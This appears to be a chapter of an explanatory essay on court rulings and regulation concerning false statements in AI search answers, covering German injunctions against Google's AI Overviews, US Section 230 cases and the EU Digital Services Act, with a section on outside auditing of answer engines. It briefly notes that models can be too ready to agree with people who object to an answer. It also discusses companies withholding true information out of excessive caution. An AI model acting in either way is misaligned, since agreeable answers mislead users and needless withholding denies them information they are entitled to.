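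In 2018 the German court gave ordinary search results more protection. A search engine has to act on a result only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that search companies usually have no contact with the people who write the pages, and that nobody could make sensible use of the web without search engines.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

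In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich had to decide whether those rules also cover written answers. The case concerned a publishing house with an online shop. When someone typed the shop's name into Google in January 2026, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" (scam). The Overview for that query began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and often changing its name. Google had thus suggested a loaded query and then confirmed its premise. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different company, didn't mention the publisher.

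The publisher's lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar Overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Google's Overviews eventually changed to include a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. On 28 May the court nevertheless ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

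Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's pages, and that the links showed users this. The court decided that the Overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, including a list of things the reader should do. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other company. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

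The court also said the protection for search results didn't apply, because Google can compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting their authors, and people can use the web without Overviews. If Google weren't responsible, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because no page's author had made the claim.

Google's lawyers said users know they have to check AI answers. The court replied that the Overview made sense by itself and gave readers no reason to check it. A newspaper can likewise be liable for a false headline even if the article inside is accurate. The court added that an Overview would be far less useful if people had to open every link. This reasoning is close to the lost-cues view, though the court had no evidence about how people read Overviews. People click less when an Overview appears, which suggests that the court was right about many readers.

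Google said in a statement that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That defence doesn't fit this case well, because the most damaging link was an unsupported claim.

| What Google shows | German ruling | When Google has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A search result | Federal Court of Justice, 2018 | After notice of an obvious violation |
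| An autocomplete suggestion | Federal Court of Justice, 2013 | After notice |
| An AI Overview | Munich regional court, 2026 | After notice at the latest, even if the violation isn't obvious |

The last row is worded cautiously because the court left open whether Google's duty to check an Overview begins before anyone complains. It didn't need to decide, since the publisher had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check claims after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whether an Overview counts as their own statement.

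Google also argued that there was no risk of repetition because the disputed text no longer appeared. The court disagreed because the algorithms could produce the claims again and Google had not signed a binding promise to prevent that. The court's order lists the forbidden claims, with screenshots of the Overviews that contained them, and applies whatever the user searches for. German courts usually read such orders as covering other statements with the same core meaning, so this kind of order suits text that keeps changing better than removal does. It may still be hard to tell whether a rewritten answer makes the same claim.

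The ruling is an interim injunction, which a court can grant without a full trial. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, but no appeal decision appears to have come out by early December.

### Berlin and Aachen

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of how much control a search company has over its written answers. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Overviews and AI Mode answers named its brands when listing cheap imitations ("scent twins" in German). The court found that the search company only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content, and neither steered what the texts said nor gave the impression that they were its own advertising.

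The two rulings can be partly reconciled because the claims were different. Under European trademark law, the perfume company had to show that the search company had used the brands in its own commercial communication, which the Munich publisher didn't have to show. The perfume company also said expressly that its case wasn't about a failure to act on a complaint. But the courts do disagree about how much control a company has over what its model writes. If a company can't steer that output, it is hard to see how it could obey an order like the one from Munich.

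A court in Aachen followed one in Munich in September. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how a doctor learned on 28 August that AI Mode was attributing a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases to him. These concerned another former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, and it said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September didn't help, and a search with other terms brought up similar texts. On 24 September the court prohibited three versions of the text. The doctor got the order in less than four weeks, but needed a lawyer and a sworn statement.

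The Aachen court said that Google could easily have found that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may be true of this mix-up, but asking the AI would be a poor general procedure because models can be too ready to agree with people. A real fraudster might also get one to say that accurate reports were false. The model would need to compare the objection with the sources.

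### The position in the United States

American law gives search companies much stronger protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Unlike the German rules, it generally protects a company even after a complaint. In 2016, a federal appeals court applied it to a Google snippet that joined the words "indecency with a child", from one court case, to the name of Colin O'Kroley, a party to a different case. O'Kroley lost because Google had only shortened and displayed someone else's text.

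It is harder to argue that Section 230 protects a written answer, because the law counts anyone who helps create or develop information as a provider of it. If an Overview contains an accusation that appears in none of its sources, it is difficult to name anyone else who provided it. The case is less clear when a summary faithfully repeats a false page. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated text, but his remark doesn't bind other courts.

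Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is suing Google over this kind of accusation. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to the complaint, they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River filed its case in March 2025, one of at least six American defamation suits over AI in two years. Mealey's' *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in January, nearly a year into the litigation, a federal judge sent what is evidently the same case back to a state court because Google had moved it to federal court too late.

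Other suits have ended without settling the matter. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name, but a judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. In 2025 the radio host Mark Walters lost a case against OpenAI over a false accusation of embezzlement. The Georgia court considered, among other things, ChatGPT's warnings that it could be wrong and the fact that the journalist who received the answer soon learned it was false. The Munich court gave much less weight to what users know about AI.

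Even where Section 230 does not apply, someone suing for defamation in the United States usually has to prove fault. An ordinary person must show that the defendant was at least careless, and a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A company seldom knows in advance what its model will write. Complaints could matter because a company that keeps publishing a claim after receiving a complaint about it can no longer say it had no warning.

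### The case against liability

If companies have to pay for false answers but face no penalty for withholding true ones, they will withhold too much. The law firm Grünecker similarly warns that treating every generated answer as the company's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The firm prefers the Berlin court's approach, combined with a duty to investigate serious complaints.

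The Munich case shows how accurate information could disappear. Google submitted customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service. The court held that Google had to prove damaging factual claims, and that anonymous reviews didn't prove them. Google therefore can't repeat its statement that the shop was unreachable by phone, even if some of the reviewers had tried and failed to get through. A cautious company might stop summarising complaints about any business, which would help dishonest businesses most. It could instead attribute the complaints to reviewers, but the court didn't rule on an answer worded that way.

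The risk is smaller for Overviews than for chatbots, since the reviews stay in the list of links. A duty that begins with a complaint also puts less pressure on a company than liability for every unchecked sentence. If the company had to remove any damaging claim that its sources didn't support after a complaint, it would have had to remove the false connection in Munich but could have kept accurately reported reviews.

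That rule wouldn't help a person named in a planted page that the answer reports faithfully. The victim could complain about the page or sue its author, if anyone can find the author. The rule also wouldn't help when a false answer damages nobody's reputation, such as one about the village of Volnoye or an invented supplement, since neither can sue.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act can cover those cases because it deals with a service's effects on society as well as individual complaints. Its strictest rules apply to search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess whether their services create systemic risks, such as harm to elections, public health, children and fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them. They must also pay for an annual independent audit and give researchers access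 to data. The European Commission can investigate companies and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

Google Search and Bing have been under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2023. The European Commission has already applied it to AI answers by ordering Microsoft, in May 2024, to hand over information about the risks of Bing's generative features.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The strictest duties don't apply yet, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with them, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

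It is less clear how far the designation extends to answers that ChatGPT writes without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function are only part of its audience, and that the decision doesn't seem to separate search from ordinary chat. They think ordinary chat might count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. This matters for auditors because users can't always tell whether an answer came from a search.

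The Act doesn't settle who is liable for a false answer. Its limits on liability cover three kinds of service, such as hosting other people's content, and *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that search engines don't belong to any of them. In any case, the Munich court held that Google couldn't rely on the protection for hosts.

Regulators can also use the duty to assess risks to question excessive caution. Fundamental rights include the right to receive information, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Act names media pluralism as well. An engine that refused to discuss Putin in Russian could therefore create a risk that its owner has to assess. But the companies write the assessments and choose their auditors, so outsiders need their own evidence to challenge the assessments.

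### How outsiders test an answer engine

An outside audit begins with a set of questions and a standard for judging the answers. The auditors put the questions to the engine, save everything it returns and have people or software grade it. They can automate a fresh browser, as Xu and colleagues did, or recruit volunteers whose browsers record what they see. They can also query the version that companies sell to developers, but it may differ from the public product. OpenAI raised that objection when Demos tested a retired model.

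Changing answers make rare errors easy to miss. If an engine makes a particular error with probability *p* each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| How often the error occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1 run | In 8 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10 | 10% | 57% | 29 |
| 1 answer in 100 | 1% | 8% | 299 |

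Martinez suggests up to eight repetitions as a starting point. Eight is reasonable for estimating an average over hundreds of questions, but too few to rule out one particular error. The same calculation applies to checking whether a complaint has worked. The doctor in Aachen would have needed about 29 answers, all free of the error, to be fairly sure that it had become rarer than one in ten.

Auditors can study personalised answers with a fresh browser or through volunteers' accounts. A fresh browser allows fair comparisons between questions, but it leaves out location history, earlier conversations and the stored memories that can make a model more agreeable. Volunteers' accounts include all of these, but volunteers ask different questions and their private conversations must be protected. Auditors could combine the methods by giving test accounts invented histories, then entering the same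 question in each account and in a fresh browser. They would still need volunteers to show which histories are realistic.

An answer engine can give a false answer because it searched for the wrong thing, found only bad pages or misread good ones. Each fault needs a different fix, but an auditor can't easily tell which one occurred because the engine's searches are usually hidden.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get more information. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service's interface. That would probably cover answers and links but not hidden searches. Researchers who pass an official vetting process can also request internal data to study systemic risks or a company's measures against them. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is already using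 this second route to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

Vetted researchers studying false answers could ask for a random sample of questions with personal details removed. Each record would need to include the engine's hidden searches, the pages retrieved, the model version, the final answer and whether the engine had checked whether to withhold it. The records would also show how often ordinary people reach a data void.
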